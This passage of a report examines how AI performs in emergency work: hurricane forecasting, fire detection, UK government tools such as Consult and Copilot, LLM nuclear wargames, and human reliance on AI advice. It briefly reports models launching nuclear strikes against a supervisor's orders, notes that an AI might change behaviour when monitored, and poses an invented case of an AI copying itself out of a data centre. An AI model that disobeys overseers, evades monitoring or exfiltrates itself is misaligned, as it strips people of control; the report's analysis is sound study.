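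The forecasters could see DeepMind's output when they wrote the official forecast, so this was not a contest between them and AI. How much worse they would have done without it is unknown. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, has said that the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. The Center's own figures show that this was not true of skill for Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead in 2025. His claim is better supported for storms that strengthen very quickly, where the official forecasts beat all the real-time models in the Center's comparison.

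Other AI models have a more mixed record. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks in 2025 better than both the centre's physics-based model and the official forecast, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes its intensity forecasts as having no skill. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms, though it applies only to the single forecast and not yet to the ensemble. When NOAA launched its own AI model, it reported better track forecasts at longer range but worse intensity forecasts. The Center's published tables for 2025 include neither agency's AI model. The Center includes a model only if its forecasts were available at least two-thirds of the time, and some AI systems did not deliver theirs reliably. An agency that bought another AI weather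 model because of DeepMind's results could therefore end up with one that badly underestimates a hurricane's intensity.

### Melissa, Isaias and the 2026 season

In October 2025, when Hurricane Melissa was still a Category 1 storm, the National Hurricane Center forecast that it would reach Category 5, the top of the scale. The Center had never forecast Category 5 for so weak a hurricane. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, report that Jamaica had almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. They credit better regional models and AI ensembles with giving forecasters the confidence to issue more aggressive forecasts. The Center's final intensity forecasts for Melissa were also better than every model's at nearly every lead time, which suggests that the forecasters' own judgment improved accuracy.

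The National Hurricane Center relied more heavily on AI for Hurricane Isaias a year later. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* says forecasters kept the official forecast close to DeepMind's from the first advisory, when many physical models showed a weaker storm on a different path. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 hurricane, as that advisory had predicted. Google claims that its forecast landfall stayed within 60 km of the actual one for the last three days. But Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) also reports that the official intensity forecast was 20–40% more accurate than DeepMind's, and that the model had poorly predicted the track of Hurricane Simon in the Pacific.

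The Center published its full verification of 2025 in March 2026, and the figures for 2026 are still unofficial. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available guidance across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and at five days it beat the official forecast by as much as 30%. The HCCA blend did best on intensity. Little of this evidence comes from the Atlantic, where NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named storms all season and one hurricane, Isaias.

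Average error also doesn't measure a forecast's steadiness, which matters a great deal to someone ordering an evacuation. A forecast that swings every six hours is hard to act on, so the Center gives up a little accuracy to change its forecasts gradually. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts jumped erratically before settling. Franklin thought the official forecast showed the right track sooner. During Isaias, the physical models were the unsteady ones, and the Center's director gave the steadiness of the AI models as one reason for relying on them.

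In 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of the blends that forecasters consult alongside individual models. Because these blends now include DeepMind's forecast, their agreement with it is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

### Finding fires and mapping damage

In the summer of 2023 California's state fire agency, Cal Fire, began testing software that looks for smoke in pictures from ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,000 cameras run by the University of California San Diego. When the software flags possible smoke, staff at a command centre check the picture and decide whether to send a crew. Software that dispatched the crew itself would count as high-risk under EU law. The university reported that in the first two months the system correctly identified 77 fires before anyone called 911.

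That is useful evidence of speed, but it doesn't give an error rate, because it leaves out false alarms, fires the software missed and fires that callers reported first. Even a tiny rate of false alarms can create a lot of work at this scale. If 1,000 cameras each supplied one picture a minute, the software would examine 1.44 million pictures a day, and one false alarm per 10,000 pictures would add up to 144 a day. Staff can dismiss most of them quickly, but sending a fire engine to each would soon exhaust the crews.

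Damage mapping has been tested more completely. After a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, Microsoft researchers working with the American Red Cross labelled some of the damaged buildings in a satellite image, trained a model on those examples, and used it to assess the rest. *Rapid Building Damage Assessment Workflow* (Robinson et al., 2023) reports that the whole process took under two hours per image. When the researchers compared the map with damage data collected after the disaster, its precision (the share of flagged buildings that were damaged) was 0.86 and its recall (the share of damaged buildings that the model flagged) was 0.80.

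At those rates, a map of a town with 1,000 damaged buildings would correctly flag about 800, miss 200 and wrongly flag about 130 undamaged ones. That is accurate enough for a relief agency choosing which neighbourhoods to visit first, but the map would be a poor basis for deciding which households get help. Results from a single tornado are also weak evidence of how well the method would work after a flood, when water may ruin a house and leave its roof intact.

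### What makes weather favourable

Forecasters trusted DeepMind's model unusually quickly. New hurricane models normally take years to refine, but this one went from its first operational season to being central to a major forecast in about 16 months. It helped that the Center had worked with Google to develop the model and already had a way to test it.

Much of that testing depends on frequent feedback. The Center issues a forecast for each active storm every six hours, and in 2025 it made 538 across its two basins. Within five days, forecasters know how each one turned out. They can compare the result with past errors, since the National Hurricane Center (2026) publishes its individual Atlantic forecast errors back to 1970. Officials use these records to estimate how wrong a forecast is likely to be. The cone on a hurricane map is built from circles sized to contain two-thirds of the official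 errors over the previous five years. For a three-day Atlantic forecast in 2026, the circle had a radius of 176 km.

Known physics also gives forecasters an independent check on a learned model, and it supplied part of the data that trained the model. It does not make every weather forecast good. The impressive hurricane results are for forecasts of the next few days, and seasonal forecasts can still be far off. Colorado State University predicted in April that the Atlantic's total storm energy in 2026 would be 73% of average and lowered that to 41% by July. The final figure was 16%, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026).

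People also have to believe the warning. Shaik, Demil and Oussalah (2025) stress in *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* that authorities need verified messages that prompt people to protect themselves. The Hurricane Center has had decades to earn that trust, and local officials have built evacuation plans around its watches and warnings. Even in weather forecasting, warnings can fail to get people to protect themselves, as happened in the Valencia flood of 2024.

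A crisis caused by AI would lack most of these advantages. Small incidents might provide some feedback, but nobody has a record of hundreds of serious ones, and incidents involving older systems may be a poor guide to newer ones. No equations predict what an AI system will do next. Researchers can partly make up for this by running the same system thousands of times under controlled conditions, which meteorologists cannot do with a real hurricane, but the results would still be uncertain if the system behaved differently outside the test. No agency has a comparable record of public warnings about AI, so officials would have to judge both the warning and the body issuing it.

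A hurricane also does not react to the forecast, but an attacker using AI, or an AI system acting against its operators' intentions, might change its behaviour if it detected monitoring. Forethought similarly expects people to hide information from software that analyses public sources.

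## The British government's AI tools for policy work

The British government has built several AI tools for analysing policy and has published tests of some of them. The tests give good evidence that software can sort and summarise text quickly, but none measured whether ministers reached a decision sooner or made a better one. Unlike weather forecasters, officials who use AI to analyse policy rarely learn within days whether a model was right, because no instrument can measure, for example, what 50,000 people meant by their comments on the water industry.

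### Which tools are still in use

In January 2025 the government launched Humphrey, a set of tools from its own engineering team, the Incubator for AI. It is named after the senior civil servant in the BBC comedy *Yes, Minister*. Global Government Forum's *Yes, civil servant* lists the five original tools, two of which had gone by the end of 2026.

| Tool | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
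| Consult | Sorts replies to public consultations by theme | Still a pilot |
| Lex | Searches legislation and court cases | Live, with public access |
| Minute | Transcribes and summarises meetings | Open-source, after a trial in 22 councils |
| Parlex | Searches parliamentary debates and questions | Closed |
| Redbox | Summarises documents and drafts briefings | Retired in December 2025 |

Redbox reached more than 6,000 users. According to the Incubator for AI's *Building better government*, the team withdrew it because departments could by then get commercial assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini. Parlex went to the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office in November 2025 and had over 700 active users. Six months later the digital government minister, Ian Murray, told a parliamentary committee that the government had closed it along with other internal pilots.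 Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) quotes him as saying that widely available products had overtaken several of the pilots and that he wanted the engineers to work on problems in areas like social housing and education.

Consult is still in use, but few officials have access to it yet. By November 2026 it had supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, all central departments will get access from 2027, subject to further testing. In September the team was temporarily turning away new consultations.

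Three of the government's own tools, Consult, Lex and Parlex, ran on commercial models from OpenAI, according to *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, a June 2025 news report archived by News Sniffer.

### How Consult sorts replies

The government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 replies. Officials or contractors usually draw up a list of themes from a sample of replies, then read every reply and label it with the themes it raises. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers a consultation on disability benefits, explains how Consult divides this work between software and staff.

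The software first groups all the replies by topic to produce a list of possible themes for each question. Policy staff read the list with some example replies, and merge, split, rename or add themes until they are satisfied. A large language model then assigns each reply to one or more of the approved themes. Reviewers see each reply beside its themes and correct them by ticking or unticking boxes. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets officials read the replies assigned to it.

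The evaluations measure agreement with an F1 score, which combines precision (here the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer thinks a reply raises themes A and C but Consult found only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. An F1 score of 1 means perfect agreement. The evaluators average the scores over all the replies.

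*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first live test, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives results from the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales.

| Consultation | Size | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, between reviewers | Time to check |
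|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | About 2,000 replies | 0.76 | Not measured | 23 seconds per answer (median) |
| Water industry | Over 50,000 replies | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | 22 hours in total |
| Disability benefits | 87,738 answers checked | 0.816 | 0.710 | 19 seconds per answer (median) |

Consult appears to save time and money. It sorted the water replies in about two hours for £240, while contractors can take months and charge up to £100,000 for a consultation, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The government estimates that manual analysis takes 75,000 working days a year and costs £20 million, or about £270 a day. At that rate, the 22 hours of checking add roughly £800, for a total of about £1,000, or a hundredth of the contractors' top price.

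Claims about the time saved across government are harder to reconcile. In September 2026, the Incubator for AI's *Building a Better Britain with AI* put the figure at 200,000 hours, but in November the government gave a figure of only "tens of thousands".

### How far the agreement scores can be trusted

Reviewers in the Scottish and benefits tests saw Consult's answer before giving their own. The UK government calls this a "non-blind" approach in its evaluation of a separate consultation tool. It resembles how officials would use the software, but it makes automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough) look like accuracy, because a reviewer who saved every answer unread would give Consult a perfect score.

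The design also weakens the Incubator's main claim, that Consult agrees with people more than they agree with each other. In the benefits test, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers, while pairs of reviewers chose identical themes for 65%. If two reviewers each changed Consult's themes for a random 27% of answers, always in different ways, each would agree with Consult 73% of the time. They would agree with each other only when both left the themes alone, or 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Consult would score higher simply because the reviewers started from its themes. The real reviewers agreed with each other more often than that, so their corrections were not random, but the comparison still favours the software. Policy staff also gave further feedback on the themes between the paired reviews and the test that produced the 73%.

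For the water replies, the government says Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The first figure gives Consult two chances to match. Software that independently matched each group 60% of the time would match at least one of them 84% of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison and show a smaller advantage.

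Consult is still a reasonable tool for its purpose. Officials mostly want to know which concerns are common, and in the benefits test the reviewers' corrections changed each theme's rank by only half a place on average. Consult also performed about the same for disabled and non-disabled respondents.

Consult did less well on answers that didn't fit its list of themes. In Scotland, reviewers marked 793 answers as raising an "other" theme, while Consult marked 47. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or were used to record a negative opinion, and most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult later condensed. In the benefits test, where staff worked from a long list, reviewers found a suitable theme for all but 4.5% of answers.

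Personal accounts were also harder. A campaign asked people how losing a disability benefit would affect their lives. In the paired reviews, Consult's F1 scores on these replies were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored only 0.48 against each other. In a later round with one reviewer per answer, Consult's score rose to 0.86, which the Incubator does not explain.

### Two results from the Copilot trials

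Many more officials have tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers a trial with 20,000 government employees from the end of September to the end of December 2024. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or around two weeks a year according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports that 82% of users would not want to go back to working without it.

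The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial with 1,000 licences and ran its own evaluation. It also found that Copilot saved time, especially on writing, but found no evidence that this improved productivity. Scheduling and generating images took longer with Copilot. Staff made slides about seven minutes faster, but Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that the slides were worse and needed correction.

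The difference comes largely from what each study measured. To say how much time Copilot saves, an official has to guess how long the work would have taken without it. People easily remember how quickly the draft appeared and forget the time they spent fixing it. An official might save 30 minutes on a draft, then spend 10 minutes correcting it and another 12 making a picture that would not have been made without Copilot. The official may report a saving of 30 minutes, but a researcher timing all the work would record 8.

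The department also used diaries and interviews, so its evidence was partly self-reported. But according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, its researchers also watched staff do set exercises, which let them compare speed with quality. The Department for Business and Trade reported that it also asked colleagues without Copilot, who had noticed no improvement in the users' productivity. Asking colleagues tests more than the time saved on a task, because someone may save 26 minutes and spend them on a longer break or on work that nobody measures.

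Neither result settles how much Copilot helps. About 70% of the department's licences went to volunteers, only about 300 people agreed to let the department analyse their data, and the evaluation did not measure what the same staff would have produced without the tool. A saving of 26 minutes is about 6% of a working day, and the department could easily have missed a gain of that size, particularly among policy staff, whose output is hard to count.

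### What the saved time would be worth in a crisis

If the 26 minutes saved per person each day are real, a crisis team of 20 would gain 520 minutes a day, slightly more than one extra colleague's working day. An exhausted team would welcome that, but it might not shorten the response, because a minister would still have to wait for legal advice or for another department's agreement.

Governments seldom hold public consultations during an emergency, but the method behind Consult could then sort reports from hospitals, councils or the public. Its weaknesses would matter more in that setting. A consultation team can tolerate missing a rare theme, but a crisis team may be looking for one, such as the first three reports of an unfamiliar fault. People would also have to choose the categories quickly, a step the Scottish reviewers found demanding and slow even without an emergency.

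The government comes closest to claiming a faster decision with the water review, where it says Consult helped to speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. It does not say by how much. The Independent Water Commission (2025) closed its call for evidence on 23 April and published its summary of the replies on 21 July, 89 days later. The two hours of sorting and 22 hours of checking were a small part of that time. About 96% of the replies came through four campaigns, and the commission's own experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations.

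It is equally unclear whether AI improves the advice ministers receive. When a member of parliament asked in May 2026 how the government ensured accuracy in AI-drafted advice, Murray pointed to an ethics framework with guidance and a self-assessment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026). A self-assessment can encourage care without showing whether the advice was right. The government could test this by giving the same problem to teams with and without the tools, timing how long each takes to make a recommendation, and having experts judge the results without knowing which teams used AI.

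### Whether routine use prepares officials for a crisis

Defenders of these programmes can reply that the minutes saved matter less than the practice in using AI. This is close to Vaintrob's argument for adopting AI before a crisis. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) likewise defends testing AI on real projects so that departments learn quickly.

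There is some evidence that skills and data outlast individual tools. Redbox's engineers went on to build other parts of Humphrey and shared what they had learned with the makers of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the public. The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version of Redbox, now called DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes two years of adapting it with civil servants who handle sensitive material. The team behind Parlex also released software that lets other AI models search the parliamentary record. Lex similarly lets them search 1.5 million sections of legislation, so a lawyer in an emergency could use whatever assistant was available to look for a relevant legal power.

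The evidence for a broad rise in officials' skills is weaker. *Back civil servants to ‘rewire Whitehall’, report urges*, from the FDA, the union for senior civil servants, describes a survey of 2,067 civil servants in which only 29% said they had been consulted about AI at work. The union wants staff to have protected time for training. According to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), the government has also postponed most of its deadlines for improving AI use from early 2026 to the autumn or later, mainly for lack of resources.

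Officials can also learn habits from practice that suit routine work better than emergencies. The Scottish reviewers hoped eventually to check only a share of Consult's answers. That is sensible for a consultation, since a few errors hardly affect the rankings. An official who did the same in a crisis might not read a crucial report.

Some work is aimed more directly at urgent decisions. In January 2026 the government announced year-long fellowships for AI specialists to build tools. Some of these tools would run offline or on secure networks and help national security and defence teams make decisions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* describes the plan but reports no results. There also seems to be no study of whether officials who use AI every day perform better in an emergency or in a rehearsal for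 one.

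## AI advisers in simulated crises

A government that already uses AI for routine work may eventually ask it what to do in an emergency. Researchers can't test such advice in a real war, so they have language models lead invented countries, or advise real ones in invented crises, and record what the models choose. The models often threaten or use force, although how often depends heavily on the simulation's rules. Experiments on people who receive AI advice also give reason to doubt that an official with the final say would reliably catch bad recommendations.

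### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models lead rival countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the crisis lasted 14 simulated days and the models chose from 27 preset actions, including trade agreements, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Another model described the consequences. All five models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict, though peaceful moves remained more common than aggressive ones and nuclear strikes were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

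Neither study shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move game about a US-China crisis. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Where they differed, the models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and on whether the researchers had it simulate a discussion among the players or simply name the team's moves. The simulated players hardly interacted, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background or preferences. This is a problem for Forethought's automated scenario planning, in which a language model plays each of the main actors.

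### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

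Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained "territory" in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more severe, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

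At least one side crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The 95% may slightly overstate actual use, because the count seems to include every action above a certain level, and two of those actions are threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

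GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. It crossed the nuclear threshold in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne suggests that its training, in which people rate answers and favour harmless ones, made it reluctant to escalate until defeat looked certain. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some of which included warnings of an imminent nuclear attack or a foreign plot to overthrow the government, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change.

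Payne offers two possible explanations for why the models so readily used smaller nuclear weapons. The models may reason about nuclear war without the fear that restrained American and Soviet leaders in 1962. Alternatively, human restraint may be weaker than it looks, because few severe nuclear crises have tested it. The study had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

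### How much the rules explain

The models may have been trying to win a game. Under Payne's rules, a side lost territory if it conceded while its opponent pressed on, and a peaceful settlement earned nothing. The instructions in one scenario told the player that success required "decisive nuclear action". Near the end of another game, GPT-5.2 justified nuclear strikes partly on the grounds that it was losing on "the only victory metric". This reasoning is sensible in a game, so it is weak evidence of what the same model would advise a real president.

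Payne hid the options' numerical values, had the models play both countries, and pointed out that different models behaved very differently in the same scenario. This suggests that the scenario alone did not determine the results. But every model faced the same reward for escalating, so the results do not show what any of them would have done without it.

League and Dawson (2026) changed the structure of Payne's game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, even when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they don't know which of their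 changes mattered. Still, an official who asks a model how to win a confrontation may get more dangerous advice than one who asks how to manage it.

Training data may also play a part. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' behaviour to their training text, which contains a lot about deterrence and coercion but little about de-escalation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, which is at least consistent with this explanation. That test, too, presented the decision as a game, and launching was always the winning move.

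People escalate in wargames as well. League and Dawson note that these games push human players towards action more than real crises do. Researchers would need to have models and people play under the same rules to find out whether models are more dangerous. Lamparth and colleagues did this, but their game had no nuclear options. Payne compares his models with historical leaders, who faced no scoring system and could have been killed by a mistake. So his study cannot show that people in the same game would have used fewer nuclear weapons.

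Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that governments should not use any wargame run by language models in planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. One concern is that a model may determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Forethought's "game master" would determine what happens. If it tended to reward force, every simulation would make force look effective.

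### Asking the models for advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the way an official might use AI, because its models recommend an action instead of playing against an opponent. The researchers are from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on whether to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied the country that the model advised and, in the crisis scenarios, sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

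In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8–22% depending on the model. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the combined rate of nuclear threats and use by 4–8 percentage points in three of the eight models.

The contrast with Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because he counted games and each game contained many choices. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two sides 32 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one would be

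1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%.

Repeated opportunities could therefore explain much of the difference, and the reward for escalation might explain the rest. An adviser that gives dangerous advice once in 50 answers would still be a serious problem if officials consulted it every hour for several days.

The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked each question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency also did not guarantee caution, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers in these scenarios and recommended nuclear use most often.

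Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a real adviser could propose. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. The study also did not compare the models with human experts, who may disagree with one another just as often. Jensen and colleagues do not consider the models suitable for nuclear decisions. They are concerned that a model may influence the assessments and options that reach the decision-maker.

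### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead an official to follow a bad recommendation without examining it, or to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it came from a machine. An official can make both errors, for example by relying on software for routine decisions and then rejecting its advice after one visible mistake. Warning people against automation bias may therefore make them reject good advice as well as bad.

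In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both excessive distrust and excessive trust of AI advice by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI tended to be slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same holds for officials, a short introduction to a new tool could turn excessive distrust into excessive trust, and an agency would have to train its staff enough to get past that stage.

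*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the US Military Academy judged AI more accurately than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. The study attributes the difference to training in decision-making and in AI. But it warns that senior commanders can also create risk by choosing to build their procedures around a flawed system. Even a well-trained officer may then have little opportunity to question it.

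Time pressure probably makes these problems worse. In Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton, says that military planners may have stronger reasons to rely on AI when they have very little time. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Leaders may find it harder to check a recommendation backed by 200 sources than one backed by three.

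### When a person makes the advice less accurate

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

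A later analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found a difference in the same direction, estimated at −0.35. It uses AI agents to find new experiments, extract their results and update the average with little human involvement, so it depends on the agents reading the studies correctly. The two estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the new estimate is not good evidence that the problem has grown.

The comparison with the better party is also demanding. Researchers learn which party was better only after scoring the answers, and an agency choosing a procedure may not know in advance. A combination can do worse than the better party and still improve on the official alone.

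In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people to predict which of two technology projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They used 30 American projects that were still raising money, so the outcomes were unknown. Each model compared every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons (30 × 29). The human participants were 346 managers and three investors with business degrees.

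The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with about 60% for the strongest human forecaster. Teams that combined human and AI forecasts did no better than the best model alone. The outcome was easy to measure and became known soon afterwards, unlike the outcomes of many decisions in a crisis. Csaszar and colleagues also cite experiments in which a language model broadened people's thinking without necessarily making their predictions more accurate, particularly when time was short.

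A person who overrules a good AI adviser can make the final decisions less accurate. Suppose the adviser is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and an official overrules it 14 times, correctly in 5 cases and wrongly in 9. The number of correct final decisions falls to 90 + 5 − 9 = 86. Overruling the adviser improves accuracy only if the official is right in more than half of those cases.

An official who is less accurate than the AI adviser will find it hard to know when to overrule it. If the official alone would be right 70% of the time and the adviser 90%, and their errors were independent, they would disagree in 34 of 100 cases. The official would be right in 7 of those and the adviser in 27. To add anything, the official has to recognise when they are right and the adviser is wrong, perhaps by using information that the adviser lacks.

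These results complicate the rule that a human must always decide, because giving a person the final say does not necessarily make the decision more accurate. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. There are still good reasons for such a rule, including accountability, legal duties of human oversight, and values that nobody has built into the software.

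Some errors do more harm than others, which average accuracy doesn't measure. If the 5 errors that the official caught were recommendations to launch an attack, and the 9 wrong refusals only delayed a press release, the official did far more good than harm. The case for human approval is strongest for severe, irreversible actions. But the official needs enough time and information to refuse, or they will be responsible for a decision that the software has in effect made.

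### Ten minutes to decide on a shutdown

In this invented example, an AI adviser recommends that an official shut down a data centre because an AI system there seems to be copying itself to outside computers. The adviser gives a confidence of 90%. The official has ten minutes and a few staff who can work in parallel. Hospitals use the same data centre, so shutting it down over a false alarm would do real harm.

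| Minutes | Check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Ask exactly what the 90% refers to | Whether the figure is accurate |
| 1–3 | Ask the adviser the same question five more times | Errors that all the answers share |
| 1–6 | Phone the data centre and have engineers inspect the outgoing traffic | Activity that the engineers cannot see |
| 3–6 | Read the original log behind the recommendation | Whether someone has altered the log |
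| 6–8 | Ask whether cutting outside connections would be enough | Whether copies have already left |
| 8–10 | Decide, and give the order | |

The 90% could be the probability that the system is copying itself or the probability that a shutdown is the best response, and these can be very different. If there is a 90% chance that the system is copying itself, but a 50% chance that a shutdown would then come too late, the shutdown would prevent the harm only 45% of the time.

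When staff repeat the question, they should change the order of the options and leave out the deadline, since either might affect the answer. If the adviser recommends something milder in two of the five answers, the official has good reason to doubt the 90%. Five identical answers would be only mildly reassuring, because the same faulty sensor could mislead the adviser each time. The engineers' inspection is more valuable because it does not depend on the adviser.

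Staff cannot work out in ten minutes how often the adviser is right when it says 90%. Suppose the agency already has a record of 50 similar alerts at that confidence, of which 30 were real. The official should then start from 60%. Suppose also that the engineers would find suspicious traffic in 80% of real cases and 10% of false alarms. If they find it, the probability rises to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 92%.

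If they find nothing, it falls to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 25%.

The value of waiting for this check depends on the cost of a shutdown. Assume that a shutdown would still work and would prevent a loss of 100. If it costs 20, the cost-loss rule puts the threshold for acting at 20%. The official should then order the shutdown whatever the engineers find, so waiting for them gains nothing. If it costs 40, because the hospitals have no backup, the threshold is 40% and the decision depends on what the engineers find. Cutting only the outside connections might cost much less, and the official could order that at once while the engineers finish.

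The official therefore needs the adviser's past record and an estimate of the harm the shutdown would cause, and the agency would have to prepare both before the alarm. If the alarm is about an AI system that copies itself, the agency might have only staged incidents to draw on.

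## Warnings that governments had and did not act on

The official in the data-centre example has a clear warning and the power to act on it. In real emergencies, governments have sometimes had serious warnings for hours or days and done little about them.

At least four constraints can delay a government's response to a warning. The government may lack a fact that would change its decision. Officials may not believe the information they receive, or it may get lost among other messages before it reaches anyone who can use it. Officials who want to act may wait for someone else's permission because it is unclear who has authority. Leaders may also have their own reasons not to act, such as fear of blame for a false alarm. A single delay may have several of these causes, and one of them mattered if the government would have acted sooner without it.

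### The Valencia flood, hour by hour

On 29 October 2024 a dana, a mass of cold air high in the atmosphere that breaks away from the main flow, brought heavy rain to eastern Spain. One gauge recorded 772 mm in 24 hours. The storm killed 236 people and caused more than €17 billion in losses, according to a report from Spain's Real Academia de Ciencias.

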